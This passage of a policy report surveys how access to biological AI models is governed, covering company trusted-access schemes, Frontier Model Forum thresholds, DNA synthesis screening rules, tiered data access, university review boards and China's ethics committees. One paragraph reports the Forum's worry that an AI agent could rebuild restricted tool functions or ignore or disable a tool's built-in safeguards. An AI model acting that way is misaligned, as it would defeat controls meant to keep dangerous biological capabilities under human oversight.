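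OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three principles for deciding who may use Rosalind. The first is beneficial use, meaning legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The second is strong governance and safety oversight, including controls to prevent misuse. The third is controlled access with enterprise-grade security, so that only approved users can reach the model, and only within a well-managed system. Two of the three concern how the organisation runs itself, whereas Carter and Butchello's checks for NTI concentrate on the individual user and, at the top level, on the user's project.

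OpenAI launched the model on 16 April 2026 for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September and began charging published prices on 5 October.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the head of a US university laboratory can apply for access through a separate academic plan, but approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. A university laboratory outside the US needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI before it can apply. All approvals cover internal work only, so a company can't use Rosalind to run a service for other scientists.

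How much an excluded scientist loses depends on the gap between Rosalind and the public models. At launch, that gap seemed moderate. Rosalind beat the mainline GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols. On a harder test, which involved predicting what unpublished RNA sequences would do, the best of Rosalind's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its mainline models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. These comparisons are for the April model, so they don't show how far GPT-6 Rosalind is ahead of the current public models.

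### Who is left out, and what they can do about it

Google DeepMind's programme is the least defined of the three. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says the company gives "trusted researchers" its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. The company had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups in the previous year, and invites more. But the announcement doesn't say what makes a researcher trusted, so scientists without existing contacts at the company would find it hard to judge their chances of getting access.

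Nationality and location affect access more than the phrase "legitimate users" suggests. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until the US government approved its return for a set of US organisations. When Mythos 5.1 was later released, it was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on opening it to others in the US and abroad. A company may therefore need government permission to give someone access to its most capable models.

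OpenAI's programmes admit organisations, so an independent researcher cannot apply. Anthropic says it vets individuals as well as organisations. Even so, a biologist at a small university in Kenya could fail to meet several of these schemes' requirements without anyone suspecting her of anything. She might have no agreement with the company, no security staff and no one to attest to the university's insider controls.

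A refused applicant has few options. OpenAI tells applicants to follow the instructions in the decision notice, to contact customer support if the next step is unclear, and not to assume that a new submission will be approved. Its guidance mentions no independent review or deadline for a decision. After approval, OpenAI can suspend or end trusted access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic's announcements of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 mention no appeal process either. By contrast, All of Us lets researchers appeal audit findings, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose a neutral body to hear appeals from virologists.

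Some of those customers may also be competitors. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments, bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and plans early drug research in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone access in order to protect its own projects, but a biotechnology company that applies for Mythos may be describing its plans to a future rival. Having an outsider review refusals would help reassure it.

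### Specialised models: safety or business?

Developers of biological AI tools also restrict access, often for reasons that have little to do with misuse. The terms of access can indicate the motive, since a developer worried mainly about safety would restrict the most dangerous functions and check who the users are, while one worried mainly about revenue would restrict commercial use.

By that test, the terms for AlphaFold 3 look mostly commercial. The ban on commercial use makes little sense as a security measure, because it excludes a vaccine company but not an academic who works on the same virus. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* in May 2024 that the company had to balance scientists' access against the ability of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, to pursue commercial drug discovery. Google DeepMind also reviews each request for the weights,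 which might keep out some suspicious users.

The two motives are easier to tell apart in ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. The company left viral data out of the open version's training data as a safety measure, and it protected its business by publishing that small version's weights for non-commercial use only. It kept the larger versions as a hosted service, which lets it both watch for misuse and charge for use. We can't tell from the terms alone which reason for hosting mattered more.

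Isomorphic has not released its latest model, IsoDDE, which predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs. The company's 27-page technical report, published in February 2026, gave other scientists little idea of how to reproduce it. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The article mentions no safety reason for withholding the model, but it does report deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds.

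Commercial secrecy guards against misuse only while it is profitable, and Isomorphic could sell access at any time without first assessing the risks. Competitors may also make the secrecy irrelevant by catching up. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open-source model Boltz-2, thinks developers can still make many improvements with existing data, and described IsoDDE as a new baseline "to match — but also to pass". If he is right, the capability will eventually be available to anyone, however cautious Isomorphic is.

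The secrecy is also a drawback in an emergency. Isomorphic has partly addressed this by setting up a unit that would use its drug design system to help governments and non-profit organisations during a new outbreak. They would benefit from the system without having a copy, but only if the company agreed to help.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

The companies judge their own models, so it is important that others can check their reasoning. They often hire specialists in biological risk, such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, to help with testing. This is useful, but outside testers do not necessarily see how the company weighed the results.

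Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some details removed. Under its policy, any outside reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes an opinion limited only by confidentiality, and can disagree with Anthropic's claims and its decisions about what to remove.

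These are strong terms, but a biological finding doesn't trigger them. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research, and when the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't assess the conclusions. Anthropic could decide that a model had crossed CB-2, or narrowly missed it, without such a review unless the Trust asked for one. A third party checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. Adding the CB-2 decision to the list of triggers would be easy, and the doubts about Mythos 5 are a good reason to do so.

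Some outside evaluators have recently had more access than the policy requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

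These four organisations are better known for studying how models work inside and whether AI systems act autonomously, deceive people or have hidden goals. None specialises in biology. A biologist with the same access could read the transcripts of the expert exercises, which weigh heavily in the CB-2 decision, and say whether she would have reached the same conclusion. MCNAIR's reviewers had to work from what Anthropic chose to publish.

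## What do industry and scientific consortia decide?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide when their own models have crossed a biological threshold. They also share information and, with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, publish joint guidance through the Frontier Model Forum. DNA suppliers and protein designers have agreed on their own rules. Most of these agreements set definitions or minimum practices, and each member still decides about a particular model, order or customer.

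### A shared threshold at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identified one threshold that all six companies used in some form. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The company should then consider further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the Forum does not tell it to withhold the model.

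The Forum also doesn't define "significantly". It acknowledges that each developer has to use its own judgement, which makes the companies' ratings hard to compare. For example, under the frameworks of May 2025, Microsoft would have rated a model "Critical" if it could help a complete beginner make and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI might have rated the same model only "High", because its "Critical" level covered more extreme abilities.

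The companies also measure "help" against different baselines. Anthropic and OpenAI use a fixed year, which becomes less realistic as time passes. Amazon uses the research and tools that are publicly available now, so its baseline rises as public tools improve. The Forum calls which baseline to use an open question.

The Forum's members fully agree only on a threshold for helping people with little skill. Several also have thresholds for helping experts, but the Forum had no common threshold for this. It recommended judging a model on several kinds of evidence, and said nobody yet knew which combination would be enough.

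Two other 2025 briefs from the Frontier Model Forum cover safeguards and the reporting of test results. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available safeguards so that companies can use the same names for them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three tiers for sharing test results, some with the public and some more narrowly, because a detailed report of what a model can do might help an attacker. This concern is reasonable, but the companies being judged are also recommending how much of the evidence outsiders should see.

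In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls for testing agents and biological tools in combination. It cites their combined abilities, and also the risk that an agent might use published papers to rebuild some functions of a tool whose developer restricts access, or might ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. For riskier work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation, logs and human review. It adds that "no single entity can manage" these risks alone.

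That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the brief only offers considerations, so no member has to run a combined test by a certain date. Most biological tools come from university groups, which don't belong to the Forum, and the Forum says AI companies are in no position to monitor all those tools. The Forum did consult outside biosecurity experts, but the companies that build the agents can't make commitments on behalf of the people who build the tools.

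### Rules that DNA suppliers wrote for themselves

DNA suppliers have had shared rules for much longer. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the trade publication GEN. They drafted the screening rules themselves (ATUM, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

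Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and flags a match. Staff then check the customer, the institution and the intended use. The consortium wrote these steps, but the supplier decides whether to make the DNA. Carter and Butchello borrowed the customer checks, in a lighter form, for users of biological AI tools.

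EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium tests a supplier's screening before admitting it but doesn't require another test afterwards. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the system useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

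In 2024, MIT researchers demonstrated how easily people could order gene fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). Their demonstration shows that screening across the market was inadequate, but not how often consortium members break their own rules, a figure nobody publishes.

Membership has grown from five companies to 36, which Berman says have about 80% of the market. The five founders had roughly the same share in 2009, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. New members have apparently kept the consortium's share steady as the market grew. The remaining suppliers matter a great deal, because someone with bad intentions needs only one company that doesn't check.

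### How much screening the law requires

The US select agent rules cover synthetic DNA that could produce a listed virus, and export controls require licences for many shipments abroad, so suppliers already have to know what they are making. But these laws depend on lists of agents, and for years the US government's general advice on screening was voluntary.

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was the first to tie screening to federal money. It directed funding agencies to require researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its practices. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

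NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers, which the consortium never did after admitting them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

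The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or companies, or suppliers that sell only to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes several American specialists who welcome the policy but see gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it covers benchtop machines only if they are newly sold, and laboratories already own many. Drew Endy of Stanford says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would partly do this.

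Other countries have gone less far, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found:

| Place | Status of screening rules | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| European Union | Proposed law; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
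| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow the consortium's rules |

There is also an international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* concludes that the scrutiny an order receives can depend less on its risk than on which supplier gets it and where.

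### Who may see the sensitive part of a paper

A much smaller arrangement gives an outside body the power to decide. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported weaknesses in DNA screening. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but publishing everything could have helped someone exploit the weaknesses. Microsoft, whose researchers led the project, consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted full openness while others wanted restraint.

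Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive material. The tiers range from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most critical software. A researcher applies with proof of who she is, where she works and what she plans to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the files.

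This arrangement is better than leaving the decision to Microsoft, because a scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong doesn't need permission from the company whose work she wants to criticise. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, which should make IBBIS more independent than it would be with an annual grant that Microsoft could decline to renew. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and the arrangement sets out how to pass responsibility to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Few of the company access programmes include such long-term plans.

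The safeguards are weakest after approval. Unlike a trusted research environment, IBBIS gives users the files and relies on them to honour their agreements. Microsoft doesn't describe an appeal for refused applicants or say how many people have applied, so it is hard to tell whether the committee is too strict or too lenient.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information, and hopes others will copy the approach. An academic group could in principle give a model's weights to a similar body so that it wouldn't have to vet strangers itself. Someone would still have to pay for the service, and most academic groups can't provide an endowment.

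### Promises by scientists

In March 2024, leading protein designers published values and commitments for the responsible use of AI in their field, and well over 100 scientists signed. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to assess the risks of their AI systems, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Berman cites these commitments as one way customers can pressure suppliers.

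There is little evidence on whether signatories have kept their commitments, which came with no auditor or penalty. No public figures show how many signatories check their suppliers, and the survey that found safeguards on very few biological AI tools covered the whole field rather than signatories specifically. The promise about DNA is the easiest to verify because purchases leave records. The November policy will make that promise a condition of funding for American signatories with federal life-science grants, but the promise to assess risks has no similar backing.

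Scientists and others who met in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar also issued short appeals on subjects including AI and biotechnology. The appeals are not binding and set few standards for measuring compliance. The meeting did lead to the Biosecurity Data Levels. NIH turned the original Asilomar recommendations into rules, but no funder has yet done the same for the anniversary appeals.

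### Self-interest and expertise

Consortium members know the subject well partly because they make money from it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that DNA companies began exploring screening partly to ensure that any government requirements would be "well-reasoned". That could mean the companies wanted to prevent rules that were clumsy for everyone or expensive for themselves. Berman notes that the gene synthesis consortium limits voting according to revenue, so its smaller members have less say over the rules they follow.

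Large suppliers now want the government to make screening compulsory. They are probably sincere about the danger, but they would also benefit, since they already pay for screening and their cheaper competitors would have to start. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could entrench the biggest companies. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy the software instead of developing it.

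Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis is even easier for AI companies to support. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the cost would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. In June 2026, AI company leaders joined scientists and former officials in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the letter's supporters. Their support is welcome, but it is weak evidence of whether their companies would accept binding rules on their own models.

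The best defence of consortia is that governments have often been slower. The gene synthesis consortium had a protocol in 2009, a year before the first federal guidance. When Wittmann and colleagues found the weaknesses in screening, they worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity groups, and improved software was in wide use before their paper appeared. A formal rulemaking process would probably have taken longer, and an agency that had never handled DNA orders probably wouldn't have known what to fix.

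Consortia can also work across borders without a treaty. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers, have joined the gene synthesis consortium and attest that they screen, although China doesn't require it. Their membership matters because China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. But *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that even willing suppliers need legal protection, which only a government can provide, before they can share security information freely.

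After 17 years, DNA screening is moving towards a sensible division of work, in which companies contribute expertise and NIST tests the results. The Frontier Model Forum could start much sooner by asking each member to publish a few examples, without hazardous detail, of test results that it would and would not call "significant". Outsiders could then check whether the members apply their shared threshold in the same way.

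## Can university review boards oversee AI models?

University groups build most biological AI tools, and neither the companies' safety frameworks nor the Frontier Model Forum's thresholds apply to them. But universities already have committees that can stop a project before it starts. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered organisms, and an institutional review board (IRB) reviews studies of people. Although IRBs already handle research that uses only data, the rules that give them power also require them to ignore the kind of harm that people fear from AI models.

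### What an IRB may decide

Institutional review boards (IRBs) work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many US agencies share. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the federal health department's version, covers research on human subjects that the government conducts or supports. A human subject is a living person whom the researcher interacts with directly or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

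A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university. It can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials may block an approved study, but they may not overrule a refusal.

How closely the board looks depends on the study:

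| Level of review | What qualifies | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed kinds of research, such as many surveys and studies of publicly available information | Usually nobody on the board, though some exemptions require a limited check |
| Expedited | Listed kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, and minor changes to approved studies | The chair or one or more experienced members, who can approve the study but not refuse it |
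| Full board | Other research on human subjects | The members, by majority vote at a meeting |

"Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In studies above the exempt level, the researcher must minimise risks to participants. The remaining risks must be reasonable given any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. A cancer trial with serious side effects can therefore pass if the drug might help patients who have few other options.

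### The harm that boards leave out

The most important limit for AI is in section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, under which a board assessing risk "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, so the drafters may have wanted to stop boards from blocking studies with politically unwelcome findings. But a stranger's misuse of a published model is also an effect of applying knowledge.

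Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Stanford, says in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that IRBs are "legally prohibited" from considering downstream consequences. The clause's wording, "should not", is a little softer than that, but boards seem to treat it as a prohibition. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, expected in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that most boards would read the clause as barring them from considering even harms to groups, such as the reinforcement of existing bias. The Justice Department's rules contain the same clause, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, so a change would probably need several agencies to agree.

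The clause also makes the test lopsided, because a board may count the value of new knowledge to society but not its danger. SACHRP points out that this favors AI research, whose most important harms fall on groups. When reviewing a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity, a board could count the vaccines it might lead to but would have to disregard the risk that someone might use it to defeat those vaccines.

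### A genome model that no committee need see

A computational biologist trains a model on public genomes of bacteria and viruses, and plans to publish the weights. Her project involves no human subjects and no handling of microbes. The table shows what each committee would do if she changed the project.

| What the biologist does | IRB | IBC |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on public microbial genomes | Nothing | Nothing |
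| Adds public human genomes | At most, someone confirms that the work is exempt | Nothing |
| Adds identifiable genomes from a hospital | Reviews the risk to the patients, mainly to their privacy | Nothing |
| Asks volunteers to try out the model | Reviews the risk to the volunteers, unless the work is exempt | Nothing, unless they do laboratory work |
| Engineers a disease-causing microbe that the model designed | Nothing | Reviews the work before it starts |
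| Publishes the weights | Nothing | Nothing |

Adding the hospital's data would bring in the IRB even if the data made the model no more dangerous. The randomised study of novices described earlier tested whether language models helped volunteers with laboratory tasks. An IRB reviewing a trial like that would ask whether the volunteers were safe, but the clause would discourage it from asking what a positive result would mean for everyone else.

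Even with a federal grant, she could publish the weights, because the July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not cover most purely computational work.

SACHRP concluded that only some AI studies needed IRB review. Those studies would probably count as minimal risk, get expedited review and qualify for a waiver of consent. The committee believed that much AI research complied with the rules without adequately protecting the people whose data it used. Its documents are advisory and do not represent the health department's official views (SACHRP, 2022).

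### Better guidance for the same job

Recent guidance helps IRBs understand AI but mostly leaves their job unchanged. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), written with the clinical research company WCG, covers research with human participants. It includes advice for each stage of development and a decision tree for working out whether the regulations apply. In its launch slides, MRCT Center (2025) encourages boards to act within their remit even when the AI is unfamiliar.

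The University of Washington has applied this approach in its medical school since August 2025. Researchers there fill in an extra form about AI, and the board reviews one stage of development at a time. In the first stage, discovery, researchers explore data and build early algorithms. In the second, translation, they test the system's performance. Neither stage is allowed to affect anyone's medical care, and both usually get expedited review. The third stage, deployment, can affect patients, so it is more likely to go to the full board. AI specialists generally advise on the second and third stages.

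Reviewing models most lightly at the discovery stage makes sense for a tool that helps doctors read scans, because the danger grows as the tool gets closer to patients. But the risk of misuse could already be high at that stage. A team could publish a model's weights, and a stranger who downloaded them could misuse the model even if it wasn't ready for a clinic.

The University of Washington also interprets "human subject" broadly enough to include some research on de-identified data, because AI might be able to identify the people the data came from. Other universities could do the same without waiting for a new regulation. But viruses have no privacy interests, and it is hard to see how any interpretation of "human subject" could cover a model trained only on data about viruses.

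In a policy brief, Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) argue that traditional IRBs are struggling to keep pace with AI, and propose matching review to a project's maturity and potential effect on people. Washington drew heavily on an earlier paper by Eto and on the MRCT framework, so these documents are not three independent views of what boards should do.

### Stanford's review before funding

In 2020, Stanford left its IRB unchanged and created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), to consider risks to society. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the panel gets its power from grant money.

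Researchers who apply for a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also submit a short statement describing the main risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. HAI first selects proposals on merit. A panel of faculty from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then reads the statements for the selected proposals. The panel may approve a statement, send comments or ask to talk, sometimes over several rounds, before it makes a recommendation to HAI. Rejection is possible but rare, and HAI releases the money only after the process is complete.

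The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the large projects and 29% of the smaller seed grants went through at least one round of discussion with the panel. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias, at 80%.

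In one of those projects, researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, they realised that someone could use it to find and develop toxic chemicals. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The panel's staff and members then began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

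An IRB would have had no reason to start that conversation. But the case is also a warning, because the researchers recognised the danger early and still couldn't find adequate guidance on how to handle it.

The survey results are encouraging about researchers' willingness to take part, but they are weak evidence that the review makes anyone safer. The researchers were describing their own plans, and nobody compared them with a similar group that had no review. The ESR's founders also ran the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews.

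The ESR has less influence once a grant begins. The panel reads a plan, often long before anyone can test the model, and reviews the project again through the annual grant report. Stanford HAI acknowledges that misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the laboratory. A second review just before a team publishes a model's weights would help, particularly if the model turned out more capable than its makers expected. A scientist who doesn't need money from a participating programme can avoid the process.

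The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also checked proposals before awarding grants. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Serious or complex cases could get a deeper assessment. NIH's limits on sharing models trained on controlled-access human genomes do apply to finished models, but their purpose is to protect privacy.

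The Stanford group has urged the US National Science Foundation to ask applicants about possible harms to society alongside the benefits they already have to describe. The group suggests that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel may take less time than creating a separate process. The proposal would reach far more scientists than one university can, but not research that the foundation doesn't fund.

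### China's ethics committees

China requires this sort of review at companies as well as universities. National rules from 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, require every organisation that does potentially problematic research to have an ethics committee. Ten government departments adopted separate rules for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them in early April.

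According to an unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, China's rules cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to, for example, life and health, public order or the environment. Before starting, the project leader applies to her organisation's committee with details of the algorithms, data, expected uses and plans for handling risks. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

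At least five members attend a full review, and the committee must include specialists in AI, ethics and law. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, as in an American expedited review. Emergency reviews should generally take no more than 72 hours. Applicants have only three working days to appeal a refusal, and they must appeal to the body that refused them.

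The committee weighs a project's risks against its benefits and asks whether the project contributes to human well-being. The AI rules have no equivalent of the American clause on long-range effects. For work on a national list, a government department also convenes outside experts, who have 30 days to review the committee's opinion. The committee then bases its final decision on their advice. The committee must generally check listed projects every six months and others every twelve.

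The AI list has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

None of them mentions biological models. In China, only the local committee would probably review the American biologist's genome model, unless she connected it to something like an autonomous laboratory. The ministries can revise the list as needed, so they could add high-risk biological models without rewriting the rules. AI systems that already face ethical requirements under China's registration and approval rules may be able to skip the expert stage.

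A committee that can consider any effect on society can also block research that the authorities dislike. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which translates an earlier draft, says the Chinese committees were meant to confirm that a technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The American clause offers some protection against this kind of political interference, which is a reason to be careful about simply deleting it.

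How the committees behave in practice is less clear. A pilot in selected cities was due to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The cities were to turn methods that worked into technical standards and then report to the industry ministry. Their reports would be more useful to other countries if they included cases where committees refused approval or disagreed with the outside experts.

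### Would two boards agree?

If every university judged its own models, oversight would depend heavily on different boards reaching the same answer. Their record with human studies is mixed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, Green and colleagues submitted one observational study to 43 medical centres run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, and ten centres agreed that it did. Thirty-one required full review, one wrongly exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky.

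Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes another study, which 68 hospitals reviewed. Approval took between one and 303 days. Most boards gave it expedited review, but some exempted it and 17% sent it to the full board. Boards even interpret simple wording differently. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* gives the example of a rule that requires "prompt" reporting of unexpected problems, which could mean within 24 hours at one institution and within ten calendar days at another.

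Review boards sometimes agree. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 hospitals in an improvement study got approval without changing the protocol, and 13 of them had it reviewed independently. Much of the recorded disagreement is about procedure and delay. It comes from health research, some of it about twenty years old, and none of these comparisons involved an AI model.

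*Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that some variation is inevitable when small groups make difficult ethical judgements. It adds that how much harm boards prevent is very hard to measure, because nobody could ethically expose a comparison group to unreviewed research. We therefore know more about how often boards disagree than about which of them were right.

Since January 2020, the Common Rule has generally required American institutions working on the same study to rely on a single institutional review board. This avoids conflicting decisions, though the chosen board can still be wrong.

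Disagreement between boards would matter more for AI models than for clinical studies. If one hospital's board is too lenient, the patients in that hospital's study bear most of the risk. If one university wrongly lets a team publish dangerous weights, people everywhere can download them, and stricter decisions at other universities on similar models achieve very little. SACHRP raised a related concern in 2022, warning that leaving group harms to individual institutions could create "a patchwork of inconsistent protections". It thought a federal approach would be better for harms that extend well beyond one institution.

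### What local reviewers do well

Lack of expertise is probably the easiest criticism to answer, at least in part. An IRB can already invite nonvoting specialists to advise it, and many campuses have computer scientists who could help. People who understand both pathogens and deliberate misuse are much scarcer. A large research university may employ a few. Small colleges may have none, but several could reasonably share a panel.

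Vague standards are harder to fix locally. Boards have decades of experience deciding whether a drug's side effects are reasonable, but no comparable experience judging how likely a stranger is to misuse a protein model. Even specialists haven't validated the cut-offs between risk levels. A board told only to weigh risk against benefit would mostly be guessing.

A university also has an interest in approving its own models, because a popular one brings it citations, grants and sometimes licence fees. The Common Rule keeps board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but only one member has to come from outside the institution. A committee inside a Chinese AI company may be under even more pressure, which is a good argument for the outside experts.

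Local reviewers have the advantage of knowing the people and the work. A nearby colleague may hear that a team plans to add new virus measurements to its training data months before any regulator could. The team can still change its plan easily at that point, but doing so after publication may be useless. Stanford's toxicity project shows that asking a question early can change what scientists do, even when nobody has a complete answer yet.

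Academic freedom is a more complicated defence. Many scientists would rather explain themselves to other faculty than ask a government for permission. But a faculty panel can be timid or hostile to an unpopular subject, and the clause on long-range effects now protects researchers from that in IRB review. Dropping the clause for AI would raise the question of why boards should ignore the long-range effects of other research. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), a blog post for research ethics professionals, suggests that the debate about AI might force them to rethink how they oversee all research.

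A university can avoid that problem by leaving its IRB unchanged, as Stanford did. It could ask teams that build biological AI tools about misuse when they apply for funding, and again before they publish the weights. The local review entities that universities must form under the July policy could sensibly do this, since their experts will already be assessing dangerous biology.

These reviewers would need somewhere to refer hard cases. An IBC can ask NIH about an unfamiliar experiment, but a university worried about a genome model has no equivalent body to ask.

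## What can regulators require?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a university to ask a government regulator before publishing a genome model. Governments have more power over the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer.

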